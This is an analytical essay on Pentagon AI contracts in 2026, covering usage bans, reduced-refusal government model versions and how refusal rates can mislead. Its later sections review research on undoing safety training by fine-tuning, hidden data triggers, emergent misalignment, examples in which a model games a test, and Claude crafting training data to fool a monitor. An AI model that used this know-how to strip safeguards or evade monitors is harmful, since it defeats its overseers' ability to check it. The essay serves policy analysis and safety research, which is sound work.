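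Anthropic's ban would apply whatever the lawyers concluded. Amodei was warning about this kind of analysis when he said that AI can combine location records, browsing history and social associations into a picture of any American's life (Fortune, 2026). But the department would decide first what the ban covers, because it is the one using the model. It could argue that a search for people at three rallies isn't "mass" surveillance, or that analyzing records it has bought isn't surveillance at all. Anthropic could dispute this only if it learned of the search, most likely from a leak or a contractor. It could then claim that whoever made the promise had broken it, and refuse to supply more models.

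OpenAI's February wording would give the lawyers' conclusion much more weight. The clause restricts only the monitoring of "private information", and existing law determines how far that restriction goes. The department could argue that records anyone can buy aren't private and that a legal search complies with the clause. To object, OpenAI would have to argue about the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, instead of about its own red line. If the lawyers turned out to be wrong, OpenAI could end the contract. That would be a useful addition to any legal remedies available to the people in the records, but it wouldn't protect them from anything the law allows.

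The March wording covers the search much more clearly. It mentions purchased personal data and, unlike Anthropic's ban, does not require the surveillance to be "mass", so it would cover the deliberate tracking of a single American. The department could still say that it was looking for foreign agents at the rallies and that any tracking of Americans was unintentional. It could also point to the opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws", and argue that the clause prohibits only illegal surveillance. This argument seems weak, because the clause would have little reason to mention purchased data if existing law already settled the matter. OpenAI might learn of the search from its classifiers if its staff can read the results, and its stated remedy would again be to end the contract.

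If Google's contract matches its spokesperson's statement, the department would decide whether the search was appropriate. The words "without appropriate human oversight" might apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case an officer's review of the list could be enough. Nobody would have to tell Google. If Google found out and disagreed, it could complain, but it would have no breach of contract to cite. Its employees would probably complain too, since more than 560 of them had signed a letter against such a deal.

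Disclaiming any veto would not change whether the search was allowed. Under a ban, the developer could not demand that the search stop, but it could still claim afterwards that the customer had broken the contract. With only a statement of intent, it could do neither. Anthropic offered the Pentagon its two bans and disclaimed any role in operational decisions, so Hegseth's charge that it wanted "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military confuses a limit on uses with a right to approve operations.

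### Who should set the limits

Michael believed that the government and not individual technology companies should have the final say, according to a person familiar with the talks who spoke to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The argument for this view runs roughly as follows:

1. Decisions about war and surveillance affect everyone, so the people who make them should answer to the public.
2. The president and Congress answer to voters, and a company's executives do not.
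3. Law and military policy already restrict both of the disputed uses.
4. A supplier that adds its own restrictions therefore overrides a decision that elected officials have already made.

Anthropic has written that democratically elected governments should shape the rules for AI. But Congress had not voted on the any-lawful-use term, which Hegseth, an appointed official, imposed by memorandum. Albergotti cites a Lawfare argument that Congress should set these rules, rather than a defense secretary and a startup's chief executive haggling over them. This is a good reply to the view that the Pentagon spoke for the voters, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had a better claim to do so.

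The two sides also disagree about how much existing law already restricts. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that federal law already prohibits mass surveillance of citizens, that Pentagon policy already restricts autonomous weapons, and that Anthropic was demanding a contractual veto in addition. Amodei replied that the law permits some domestic surveillance and did not anticipate what AI can do with large amounts of data about Americans. The change to OpenAI's contract supports his reply, because the added language would have been unnecessary if the law had clearly ruled out the surveillance of Americans with purchased data. The restriction on autonomous weapons is largely the Pentagon's own policy, so the Pentagon can loosen it.

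Anthropic denies that it was overriding elected officials and says it was only declining to sell. Amodei accepted that the department could choose another supplier, but the Pentagon had some reason to doubt that this gave it a free choice. In its complaint, Anthropic called Claude the only frontier model on the department's classified systems, and an official admitted to Axios that replacing it quickly would be hard because rival companies were "just behind" in specialized government applications. Another official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." Anthropic's refusal therefore gave it bargaining power for some months, but not a veto, because the department already had a working copy that Anthropic could not switch off.

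Developers have an argument of their own, which relies on what they know about their models:

1. Each model fails in its own ways, and its developer has studied those failures most closely.
2. In some uses, a failure could kill people or expose them to searches that nobody intended.
3. The law has not yet caught up with what the models can do.
4. A company may refuse to sell its product for a purpose it considers unsafe.

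On this view, developers should set limits at least until the law does. In an interview quoted by Pirate Wires, Amodei said that for now "we are the ones who see this technology on the front line".

The government can reply that if Anthropic knows how a model fails, it should warn the customer and let the customer decide. The Pentagon runs its own tests on each new version of Claude and knows far more than Anthropic about the operations involved. Anthropic can answer that it has never tested Claude for either disputed use, and that a test with imitation prompts may miss rare failures, which matter a great deal in a weapon. This seems a strong reason to keep the weapons ban for now. But good test results could remove that reason, and Anthropic said only that "today's" models are not reliable enough.

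Anthropic's expertise gives less support to its surveillance ban. Anthropic did make the technical point that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But its main objection is that mass surveillance violates fundamental rights, a problem that a more reliable model would make worse. AI engineers have no special authority on rights, so for this ban Anthropic has to rely on the gap in the law and on its freedom to refuse a sale.

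A developer's freedom to refuse also protects the public less than it might seem to, because a refusal has little effect if another company will sell. A Pentagon official said that xAI had already agreed by February 24 to the use of Grok in classified settings. A developer's ban can keep its own model out of a program, but it can prevent the program only if every other capable developer insists on the same ban or the other developers' models aren't good enough.

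Both negotiators also had interests at stake. Michael suspected Anthropic of leaking the talks to attract OpenAI's researchers and customers who dislike Trump. Michael had held stock in xAI, a direct competitor of Anthropic. These interests don't show that either was wrong about who should set the limits, but they make private negotiation look like a poor way to set them. Legislation would address both the objection that nobody elected Anthropic and Anthropic's objection that the law is out of date.

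### Limits proposed in the 2027 defense bill

Congress had not enacted any such limits by late October 2026. The bill most likely to include them was the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual law that sets defense policy. The House and Senate armed services committees approved separate versions in June, by 44–12 and 18–9 according to MeriTalk. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares a bill that the full House had passed with one that had passed only the Senate committee. On October 22, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged lawmakers to include guardrails. Both chambers have to agree on one text before it goes to the president.

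The Senate committee's version of the defense bill deals mostly with weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, it would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" by law and partly define what that involves. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down, and the system would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision on "ultimate human responsibility". *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes it as keeping lethal force under human authority. The Pentagon's testing office would check that systems work in realistic conditions, although the department has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The bill would also set up a store of information on failures and near misses.

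The Senate text contains one absolute ban, on using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not ban AI in nuclear targeting, although Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed doing so in a separate bill, and it largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons. Anthropic's weapons ban therefore goes further than the committee would. The main advantage of the Senate text is that a defense secretary could not repeal it by memorandum. It might also strengthen OpenAI's contract, since OpenAI's clause would apply more widely if a statute required human control in more cases.

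The committee did less about surveillance. Its protections are less specific than those in several bills by Democratic senators, so the text may well not settle whether the search through purchased phone records is legal. In that case, the department could conduct the search under a term allowing any lawful use if its lawyers approved.

In October, a bipartisan group of senators proposed a bill that would direct the secretary of defense to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The government could learn more about the models it uses from the reports, but the voluntary guidance would not prohibit any use of them.

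## Government versions that refuse less

An analyst who ignores the usage policy still gets no answer when the model declines a request. Government customers have asked for reduced-refusal versions, which are models made for government users that decline fewer of their requests than the commercial version does. At least one developer has built them.

Not every government product refuses less. ChatGPT Gov, which OpenAI launched in 2025, is a version of ChatGPT that agencies can run in Microsoft's cloud. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes its hosting and the administrative controls that help agencies follow security rules. Neither affects which requests the model answers.

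### Three reasons to lower refusals

A developer might lower refusals for any of these reasons:

- Misread requests: the request is legitimate but looks dangerous. A model may decline to translate a document marked "top secret" even though the person asking has clearance to read it.
- Authorized users: the developer doesn't want the public to have certain help but accepts that this customer may have it. Planning a military operation is an example.
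- Unwanted limits: the developer wants the model to decline a task for this customer too, and the customer wants that limit gone. For Anthropic, mass surveillance of Americans is such a task.

A government version of a model can refuse less for three reasons. It may have stopped refusing requests that it misread and that the developer never wanted it to decline. The developer may have decided to allow some requests for an authorized user, then retrained the model accordingly. Or the customer may have removed a limit it didn't want. Only in the third case does the model do something that its developer still wants it to decline.

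It can be hard to tell which reason applies. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic closed the account of a researcher who had used Claude in work on making bird flu more virulent. Anthropic found no concrete sign of bad intent in this or similar cases and accepted that the work may have been beneficial, for example in developing vaccines, but closed the accounts as a precaution. If a government laboratory sent the same prompts, Anthropic might see them as misread requests, as requests for help that only authorized users should get, or as requests nobody should make of a model.

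Training is also less precise than these sets suggest. If a developer trains a model to analyze intercepted calls between foreign officials, the model may become more willing to analyze calls between Americans, because the transcripts look very similar. The developer can lose a refusal it wanted to keep while removing another, so it has to test for this.

Lowering refusals for authorized users also relies on a check outside the model. The model can't confirm who is typing, so the developer has to trust that the network admits only those users. If someone copied the weights off that network, the copy would also refuse less, whoever used it.

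### Claude Gov

Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, about three months after the Pentagon had begun using it. Anthropic said the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and are better with intelligence documents, cybersecurity data, and languages and dialects that matter to national security. Agencies had previously used ordinary Claude 3 models through Amazon's cloud, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*. A person familiar with Claude Gov told the outlet that the new models could work in top secret settings. Amodei wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to provide custom models for national security customers.

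The announcement mentions fewer refusals only for classified material. In its complaint against the government, Anthropic said more broadly that Claude Gov is "less prone to refuse" requests that it would not allow from civilian customers, including ones involving military operations, threat analysis and classified documents. The complaint also mentions a "custom fine-tuned version" of Claude for classified networks. If this is Claude Gov, as seems likely, Anthropic changed the model's weights and not only the filters around them.

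All these examples involve misread requests or authorized users. Anthropic's contract terms for government customers were looser than its public policy, and it trained Claude Gov to match those terms. Nothing public suggests that it made the model less likely to refuse mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, the two uses it continued to prohibit. But Anthropic doesn't seem to have said that Claude Gov would refuse these uses.

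### The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention

In 2025, the commercial Claude refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which shows what can happen when an agency uses a model made for the public. The order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California does not describe those prompts. Some may have concerned pathogens, since the CDC studies dangerous diseases, but this is a guess.

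Anthropic says it acted promptly to let the agency use the model in a way "appropriate to the CDC's mission and expertise". The mention of expertise suggests that Anthropic treated CDC staff as authorized users who could get help it withholds from the public. The order doesn't specify the fix, which could have been a different model, looser filters or new instructions to the existing model. It took some time, since Anthropic was still describing the problem as "almost resolved" in an email to the Pentagon sent in December 2025 or later.

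The government later cited this episode in court as one reason the Pentagon had lost trust in Anthropic. The court found no sign that the CDC thought Anthropic had caused the refusals maliciously or negligently, or that the agency was unhappy with the solution. So the episode is poor evidence that Anthropic was imposing its views on a customer. But it does give the government a practical reason to want its own versions, because an agency with urgent work can't easily wait for its supplier to learn of a refusal and arrange a fix.

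### OpenAI's Mission Models

When OpenAI won its Pentagon contract in June 2025, it said it intended to offer the government custom models for national security, according to The Washington Times. A later modification of the contract, numbered P00003, requires OpenAI to test, evaluate and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", Biddle reports. The modification defines these as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates".

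The definition makes no exception for prohibited uses, so it could cover all three reasons for lowering refusals. The papers don't identify which requests the Pentagon had in mind. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined to help prioritize targets for drone strikes, and a military customer might reasonably want a model that helps with lawful strikes. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thought the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". She may be right, but a model could also have a low refusal rate because it answers every permitted request and rarely receives a prohibited one.

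OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said that the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI had rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract doesn't include it. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

The Justice Department, which represents the Pentagon in The Intercept's lawsuit over the papers, changed its account twice:

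1. Its lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed and executed version.
2. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew this and said the Pentagon needed time to investigate.
3. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, also promised The Intercept a full explanation and then stopped replying. No corrected contract seems to have become public by early December 2026.

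Some evidence suggests that the clause was once in force. The Intercept had asked only for executed contracts, and none of the papers it received were labeled as drafts. It found the request for fewer refusals in two documents, so if these were drafts, the government released both by mistake. In a separate paper, signed by OpenAI and the government on February 6, 2026, OpenAI agreed to P00003. But P00003 may have gone through several drafts under the same number, and the two parties may have signed a later one without the clause.

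The Pentagon's denial is also narrower than OpenAI's. It would hold even if the clause took effect on February 6 and was removed when the two sides amended the contract on February 27, because the clause would not be in any active contract now. OpenAI's denial rules this out, since the company says it never agreed to such language. The corrected document would probably settle the matter. For now, it is safe to conclude that the Pentagon wanted the clause, because OpenAI attributes the wording to the department, but it is uncertain whether OpenAI accepted it.

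Even if OpenAI did reject the wording, it may still be making Mission Models. The February 27 amendment has the same heading about testing and refining them, but all the text below it is blacked out. The next day, OpenAI wrote that it was unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work. It could keep those safeguards and still train a model to stop misreading legitimate requests.

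OpenAI also criticized unnamed rivals for having "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" and for relying mainly on usage policies. Claude Gov, whose monitor cannot block anything, partly fits this description. But OpenAI's criticism makes no distinction between correcting a model's mistakes and removing a limit.

### Google's safety settings

Google reportedly must help adjust its safety settings when the government asks. This is the least documented of the four cases. The contract is classified, and Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* (2026), based on a report by The Information, doesn't mention this requirement. The article does mention a reported term that denies Google "any right to control or veto" what the government decides to do.

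A Google spokesperson said the company was providing "API access to our commercial models, including on Google infrastructure". An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send prompts to a model and receive its answers. The statement suggests that the Pentagon is using Google's commercial models and not a special version. In that case, the safety settings may be filters around the model, which Google could loosen without retraining it. If "safety settings" also covers refusals that the model learned in training, Google might have to make a version that refuses less on request.

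Whether Google may refuse also matters. If the duty has no exceptions, the government could ask Google to turn off a filter that blocks domestic surveillance, and Google would have to help even though its spokesperson says its AI should not be used for that. If the duty covers only filters that interfere with agreed work, it would resemble what Anthropic did for the CDC.

### Who makes the change

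Anthropic decided how to train Claude Gov, and it worked with its partners and the government to solve the CDC's problem. Under the disputed clause, OpenAI would have refined the Mission Models itself. Google reportedly has to help change the settings, but it is unclear whether Google or the government would make the changes.

A developer that makes the change itself chooses the training examples. To teach a model to handle intercepted messages, the developer can include many that the model should analyze and some requests that it should still decline. The developer can then compare the new version with the commercial one to find refusals that were lost by accident, and retrain the model before delivery. It also knows what it changed and can apply what it learned to the next version.

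An agency that retrains its own copy would probably choose examples of the work it wants done. It has little reason to include requests that only the developer wants declined, and it may not know which ones those are. The developer wouldn't see the new examples or test results. It might not learn that the agency had changed the model, in which case it couldn't object or warn about a side effect.

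A developer that does the training itself has less control if the customer sets the target. If OpenAI had agreed to deliver minimal refusal rates, its engineers would have had to remove refusals until the Pentagon was satisfied. They could still have chosen the method and noticed side effects, but OpenAI would have had trouble defending a refusal it wanted to keep. Anthropic seems to have had more freedom, because it built Claude Gov from customers' feedback and kept its two bans in the contract.

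A developer can also decline to make such a version. An agency without the skill or permission to retrain the model would then have to accept the commercial version's refusals or find another supplier. The developer loses this bargaining power over a copy once it delivers a reduced-refusal version that it can no longer access, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov.

### What a single refusal rate can hide

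Suppose a Pentagon office sends a model 1,000 requests. The developer permits 950 of them for this customer and prohibits the other 50. The table uses invented numbers to compare a commercial model with two possible government versions.

| Model | Refusals among 950 permitted requests | Refusals among 50 prohibited requests | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial model | 190 | 48 | 23.8% |
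| Version A | 10 | 45 | 5.5% |
| Version B | 55 | 0 | 5.5% |

Both government versions refuse 5.5% of requests overall, down from 23.8% for the commercial model. Version A's reduction comes almost entirely from answering permitted requests that the commercial model had declined. Version B answers every prohibited request and still declines more permitted ones than Version A. The two versions would be equally good under a contract that specified only the overall refusal rate.

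The overall rate r combines two separate rates:

r = (1 − q)a + qb

Here q is the share of requests that the developer prohibits, a is the refusal rate on permitted requests, and b is the refusal rate on prohibited ones. In the example, q is 5%. For Version A, a is about 1% and b is 90%, and for Version B, a is about 6% and b is 0%.

A very low target can also force a developer to give up limits. A model that declined all 50 prohibited requests and nothing else would have a refusal rate of 5%. If the contract required 2%, the model could decline only 20 requests, so it would have to answer at least 30 of the prohibited ones even if it never refused a legitimate one.

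In real use, prohibited requests are probably much rarer than one in 20. If one request in 1,000 were prohibited, the share of requests answered would differ by 0.1 percentage points between a model that declined prohibited requests and one that answered them. That difference would be hard to see in ordinary usage figures, so testers have to write prohibited requests themselves and count the answers separately.

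They also have to agree on what counts as prohibited, or they could read the same log and disagree about whether the model refuses too much. Suppose 40 of the 50 prohibited requests are lawful searches of purchased data about Americans, which the developer bans. By the developer's standard, all 45 of Version A's refusals among those 50 requests are correct. If the Pentagon counts every lawful request as legitimate, at least 35 of those refusals are mistakes.

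A count of refusals also misses requests that a model answers badly. Fortune (2026) reported in June on a backlash over a commercial Claude model that downgraded some requests and rejected others. Anthropic said this was partly for national security, because it didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips. A downgraded request can still produce an answer, so testers who only count refusals would record it as a success. They would need to judge the quality of answers too, especially if users don't know when they're getting a weaker answer.

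### How these versions are tested

Anthropic's main public claim about testing is that Claude Gov "underwent the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models". Its announcement doesn't include the results or how much less the models refuse. The claim is also hard to interpret, because a version meant to behave differently should get different results on some tests. If a test checks whether Claude declines to help plan an attack, a military version might fail it by design. Anthropic would have to decide which failures were acceptable, and it hasn't published how it decides.

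The cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new version of Claude, and these tests should be good at finding refusals that would hinder an analyst's work. They may be less useful for detecting when Claude has stopped refusing something, since the Pentagon has little reason to check whether a model still declines lawful work that only Anthropic objects to. The public record doesn't show whether the tests include any prohibited requests.

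The contracts that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in 2025 allow some exchange of test material. According to The Intercept, the Pentagon could give the companies benchmark datasets for military uses, and the companies agreed to brief the Pentagon on how their models perform. With such data, a developer could find out which legitimate requests its model misreads, without the developer having to see live classified prompts. No refusal rates from this exchange seem to be public. For Mission Models, the heading of the OpenAI contract refers to testing and evaluation, and the only released description of that work is in the text whose status is in dispute.

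Khlaaf told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products, and called for independent assessment. The same conflict applies to reduced-refusal versions, even if both sides act in good faith. The developer wants to sell a useful model, the customer wants one that does what it asks, and neither gains much from publishing how many prohibited requests the model answers.

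Classification makes outside testing harder but not impossible. Anthropic says in its complaint that in 2024 it became the first frontier AI company to work with the Department of Energy to evaluate a model in a top secret environment. Evaluators with clearances could test Claude Gov similarly, using pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether the people in a set of intercepted messages are foreigners or Americans. If the model analyzed both sets equally readily, the evaluators would know that its training had not taught it to treat them differently. They could publish separate refusal rates for permitted and prohibited requests without revealing any classified prompt.

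## Whether safety training survives changes made by the holder

Test results apply to a model only until someone changes the model. Once a model runs on a government network, its holder may be able to change the instructions it receives, the safety systems around it or its weights. Each change requires a different kind of access.

### Instructions, safety stack and weights

Most chat products place standing instructions ahead of the user's first message. These might tell the model that its users are intelligence analysts and that it should cite the reports it relies on. Whoever runs the program that sends the prompts can rewrite the instructions without changing the weights, and can undo the change by restoring the old text. New instructions may make a model refuse more or less often, but its safety training remains and may override them.

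Changing the safety stack requires administrator rights on the machines that run its classifiers and filters. An administrator could raise the score at which a filter blocks a prompt, or turn the filter off. The model would stay the same, but more of its answers would reach the user. OpenAI says it runs this software itself for the Pentagon, so the Pentagon would have to ask OpenAI for such a change or take over the machines.

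A holder of the weights can weaken a model's safety training by training the model further, unless encryption or locked hardware prevents this. Besides the weights, the holder needs chips, training software and examples for the model to learn from. The license determines who owns the altered model.

An agency that uses a model may not be able to retrain it on its own. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Palantir and Amazon Web Services ran the software platforms and cloud services that hosted Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks. This suggests that the weights were in Amazon's data centers, in which case the Pentagon might have needed a contractor's help to change them.

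### Training a model to resist tampering

Ordinary safety training shapes how a model behaves when the developer delivers it. Tamper-resistant training aims to produce a model that is useful as delivered and still declines harmful requests after a hostile holder has trained it further. Because the developer can't know what data the holder will use, it has to train the model against attacks of its own.

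*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents a method of this kind called PATCHER. The developer first simulates an attack on a copy of the model and records how far each weight moved. Call this set of movements δ. It then goes back to the original and trains it to minimize

α·L(θ + δ) + (1 − α)·L(θ)

where L measures how far the model's answers to harmful requests fall from safe ones, and α sets how much the attacked version counts. The model therefore learns to answer safely both as it is and with the damage added. Earlier methods computed a new attack for every small correction, which was so expensive that they could only simulate short ones. PATCHER reuses the same δ for many corrections and can afford a longer attack.

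The main tests used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, or learned numbers, and others used models with 4 and 8 billion. After harmful further training, the small model with PATCHER complied with 18% of the harmful requests in one benchmark, compared with 56% for a model that had only ordinary safety training. With a different dataset for the harmful training, the figures were 71% and 76%, so PATCHER made little difference. Because the holder picks the dataset, a developer has to worry about the worst case.

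Defenses against tampering also have a history of doing well in their inventors' tests and badly in other people's. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, while outside testers put the best result at several hundred. *TamperBench* itself tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defenses, against nine kinds of tampering. It searched for the most damaging settings for each pairing of model and tampering method, counting only results where the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Tampering pushed all 21 models above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, which measures how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests.

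Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defenses to three models with about 8 billion parameters each. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. TAR, an earlier defense that also trains the model against simulated attacks, lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and did not lower it on the other two. A publicly released model with TAR built in scored about 18% on the general test, against 45% for the undefended version, a loss few customers would accept. Results were better against a deliberately weak attack of at most 64 steps. Against that attack, a defense called Booster, once tuned, cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only to 0.41 on another.

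Most of these models are far smaller than the ones governments buy. Hossain and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with having studied only refusal-based defenses. Their preliminary tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave harmfulness scores between 0.86 and 0.93, so size alone doesn't seem to help. They did not test PATCHER, which appeared four months after their study. For now, tamper-resistant training might protect against a careless holder or one with few resources, but a developer shouldn't rely on it against a state that has decided to retrain its copy.

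### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can also try to leave nothing dangerous in the model for a holder to uncover. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the data before training began. Their software searched each document for a list of suspicious terms. The strictest version discarded every document with two or more of them, 8–9% of the total. A milder version sent some of those documents to a classifier and kept the ones the classifier judged harmless.

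O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, with and without filtering out text on dangerous biology. The filtered models performed much worse on the dangerous topics and about as well on everything else. The researchers then tried to add the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on the kind of text they had removed. The models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier methods had managed. Harmless further training on Wikipedia articles didn't add the knowledge either. The same harmless training quickly defeated a rival defense, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material.

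O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips, a tiny fraction of what the supercomputer at Los Alamos has. They expect the shortage of good training text to be the bigger obstacle, since the public dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make. The shortage would hold back a small group, but a state with its own weapons scientists and secret archives may already have better material. A filtered model could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and no defense they tried withstood further training combined with supplied documents. They add that their models were weak for their size, had no training as chat assistants and were tested mostly on multiple-choice questions.

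A more basic limit for a developer with a usage policy is that filtering seems to work on knowledge, such as how to modify a virus, but not on tendencies, such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Neither of the two uses Anthropic bans requires rare knowledge. Matching phone records to home addresses, for example, takes ordinary data skills that any office would want a model to have, so no filter could prevent surveillance use and still leave a model worth buying.

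Some agencies would also object to the missing knowledge, since a biodefense laboratory, for example, needs a model that understands pathogens. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could give trusted users a separate database for the model to consult. This would work well as long as the developer controls access, but an agency that holds the weights can give the model any documents it likes. Several frontier developers have mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had described precisely what it removed or how well the filtering worked. It is therefore hard to know whether any model on a classified network has this protection.

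A developer might make the behavior it wants harder for a holder to remove by instilling it during pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that models resist later training and drift back toward tendencies they picked up in pretraining. Safety training usually comes after that stage, which may be partly why it is easy to undo. But O'Brien and colleagues also tested models whose pretraining data had been cleaned of toxic text, and these did not consistently resist later tampering better than models trained on unfiltered data.

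### Damage that nobody intended

An agency is more likely to fine-tune a model to improve its summaries or teach it a rare dialect than to remove refusals. Fine-tuning for these ordinary purposes can also weaken safety training. *TamperBench* found that training on harmless or specialized data made models more willing to answer harmful requests, with little loss of ability. The effect was much smaller than that of hostile training, but an agency that wasn't looking for it could easily miss it.

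Narrow training can also change how a model behaves in unrelated areas, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The term comes from an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained models only on answers to coding requests. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that each answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), which reuses the dataset, puts its size at about 6,000 examples. The trained models misbehaved in areas well beyond programming. A military cyber unit could plausibly have a collection of flawed code and consider it purely technical material.

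Researchers have since produced the effect in many kinds of model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists successful attempts using bad advice, rewards for cheating and even harmless data. It also warns that the measured rates depend heavily on who or what judges the answers and on the cutoff used, and that a model that has only become less capable can look misaligned. A percentage from one of these experiments is therefore weak evidence of what would happen to a different model with different data.

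*Emergent Misalignment and the Anthropic Dispute*, a forum post from March 2026, applies this research to the debate over Anthropic's bans. It argues that using frontier models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons creates a serious risk of emergent misalignment. The argument holds only if someone trains the model for those tasks. Using an existing copy to search phone records doesn't change its weights, but a program that relied on such searches would have good reason to fine-tune a model for them, and the argument would then apply.

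### Training data that passes screening

Several studies from the second half of 2026 suggest that reading the data before using it catches fewer problems than one would hope.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) tested pairs of datasets that teach a model false facts. In each pair, only one version made the model misaligned. Two automatic classifiers read 400 answers from each dataset and flagged at most 2.25% of them, although they could recognize other kinds of harmful text. A program that counted words told the two versions apart with 89% accuracy, but this fell to 60% for a fact it hadn't seen, when guessing would give 50%. Intelligence reports often contradict what a model has learned from public sources. Whether training on them resembles training on the harmful version is an open question, and checking the reports for offensive content wouldn't answer it.

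*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found misalignment in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters even after training on well-behaved examples. In Anthropic's *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues told Claude to write data that would make a small research model misaligned while passing a monitor similar to the ones the company uses in production. Claude could practice against the monitor and eventually succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. This shows that such data exists, but because Claude was trying to fool the monitor, it doesn't show that an agency is likely to collect such data by accident.

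The most awkward result for an agency is that adding clean data to a training set can bring out a hidden effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told one copy of a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then trained a fresh copy on those lists, which contained no German, and it still answered in English. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the new copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

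A small equation explains how this could happen. Suppose the model learns

German = a·(number task) + b·(Michael)

where each bracket is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. In Michael's lists both features are always present, so training requires only that a + b = 1, and Clarke and colleagues think it tends to put most of the weight on a. An ordinary question about, say, cooking isn't a number task, so only b counts, and b is small. The clean lists are number tasks without Michael or German. They force a down to 0, which pushes b up to 1, and any mention of Michael now sets off the German.

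The same thing happened with misbehavior, though to a lesser degree. Clarke and colleagues used examples in which an assistant is told that passing a test is its only goal, and games the test. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these examples alone, then given that same instruction, gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 7% of the time, much as it did without the training. When the examples made up a fifth of the data and the rest was clean, the rate rose to 16%. Under a normal instruction, the rate didn't change. An agency that tested the effect of the suspicious fifth on its own, or tested the model only with normal instructions, would have missed the increase.

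Agencies may also use one model to write training data for another. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that misalignment can pass between models through lists of numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations such as 666. This transfer depends on the two models sharing the same starting weights. An agency would meet that condition if it used its altered copy to write data for the next round of training on the same model.

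### An agency trains a copy on intelligence reports

Suppose a developer publishes a safety evaluation in which its model declined 96% of prohibited requests. An agency that holds the weights wants better summaries, so it fine-tunes its copy on 20,000 intelligence reports with their summaries and 80,000 ordinary office documents. These numbers are invented, but the procedure is normal. Every report begins with a classification marking, and every example ends with the model doing what the analyst asked.

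The agency tests the new copy on 500 reports, finds the summaries much improved and starts using it. The developer still lists 96% on its website, but that figure is for weights the agency no longer uses. The figure for the new copy might still be 96%, or it might have fallen to 70% because the new examples never showed the model declining anything. It might also depend on the marking, much as the German answers depended on Michael. In that case, the model would refuse normally in a test without markings but comply when a request looks like a report.

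Other parts of the evaluation would also go out of date. If the developer had measured how often the model misleads users or gives dangerous medical advice, emergent misalignment could have changed those rates, even though the reports had nothing to do with medicine. Probes that monitor the model might become less accurate, because the developer built them for the original weights.

The agency can therefore no longer cite the developer's evaluation as evidence and has to produce its own. This doesn't mean that the agency has made the model dangerous or that it shouldn't have trained it.

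### Who would notice the change

Anyone who can read the weight files can easily tell whether they have changed. A standard program turns a file into a short fingerprint, and altering even one weight changes the fingerprint. If the fingerprint covers every file the model loads, it will reveal any retraining, but not what the retraining did. A developer without access to the files can't compute the fingerprint.

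To find out what changed, someone has to give both copies the same prompts. The tests in this example should include:

- prohibited requests, with and without the classification marking
- questions on subjects that have nothing to do with intelligence
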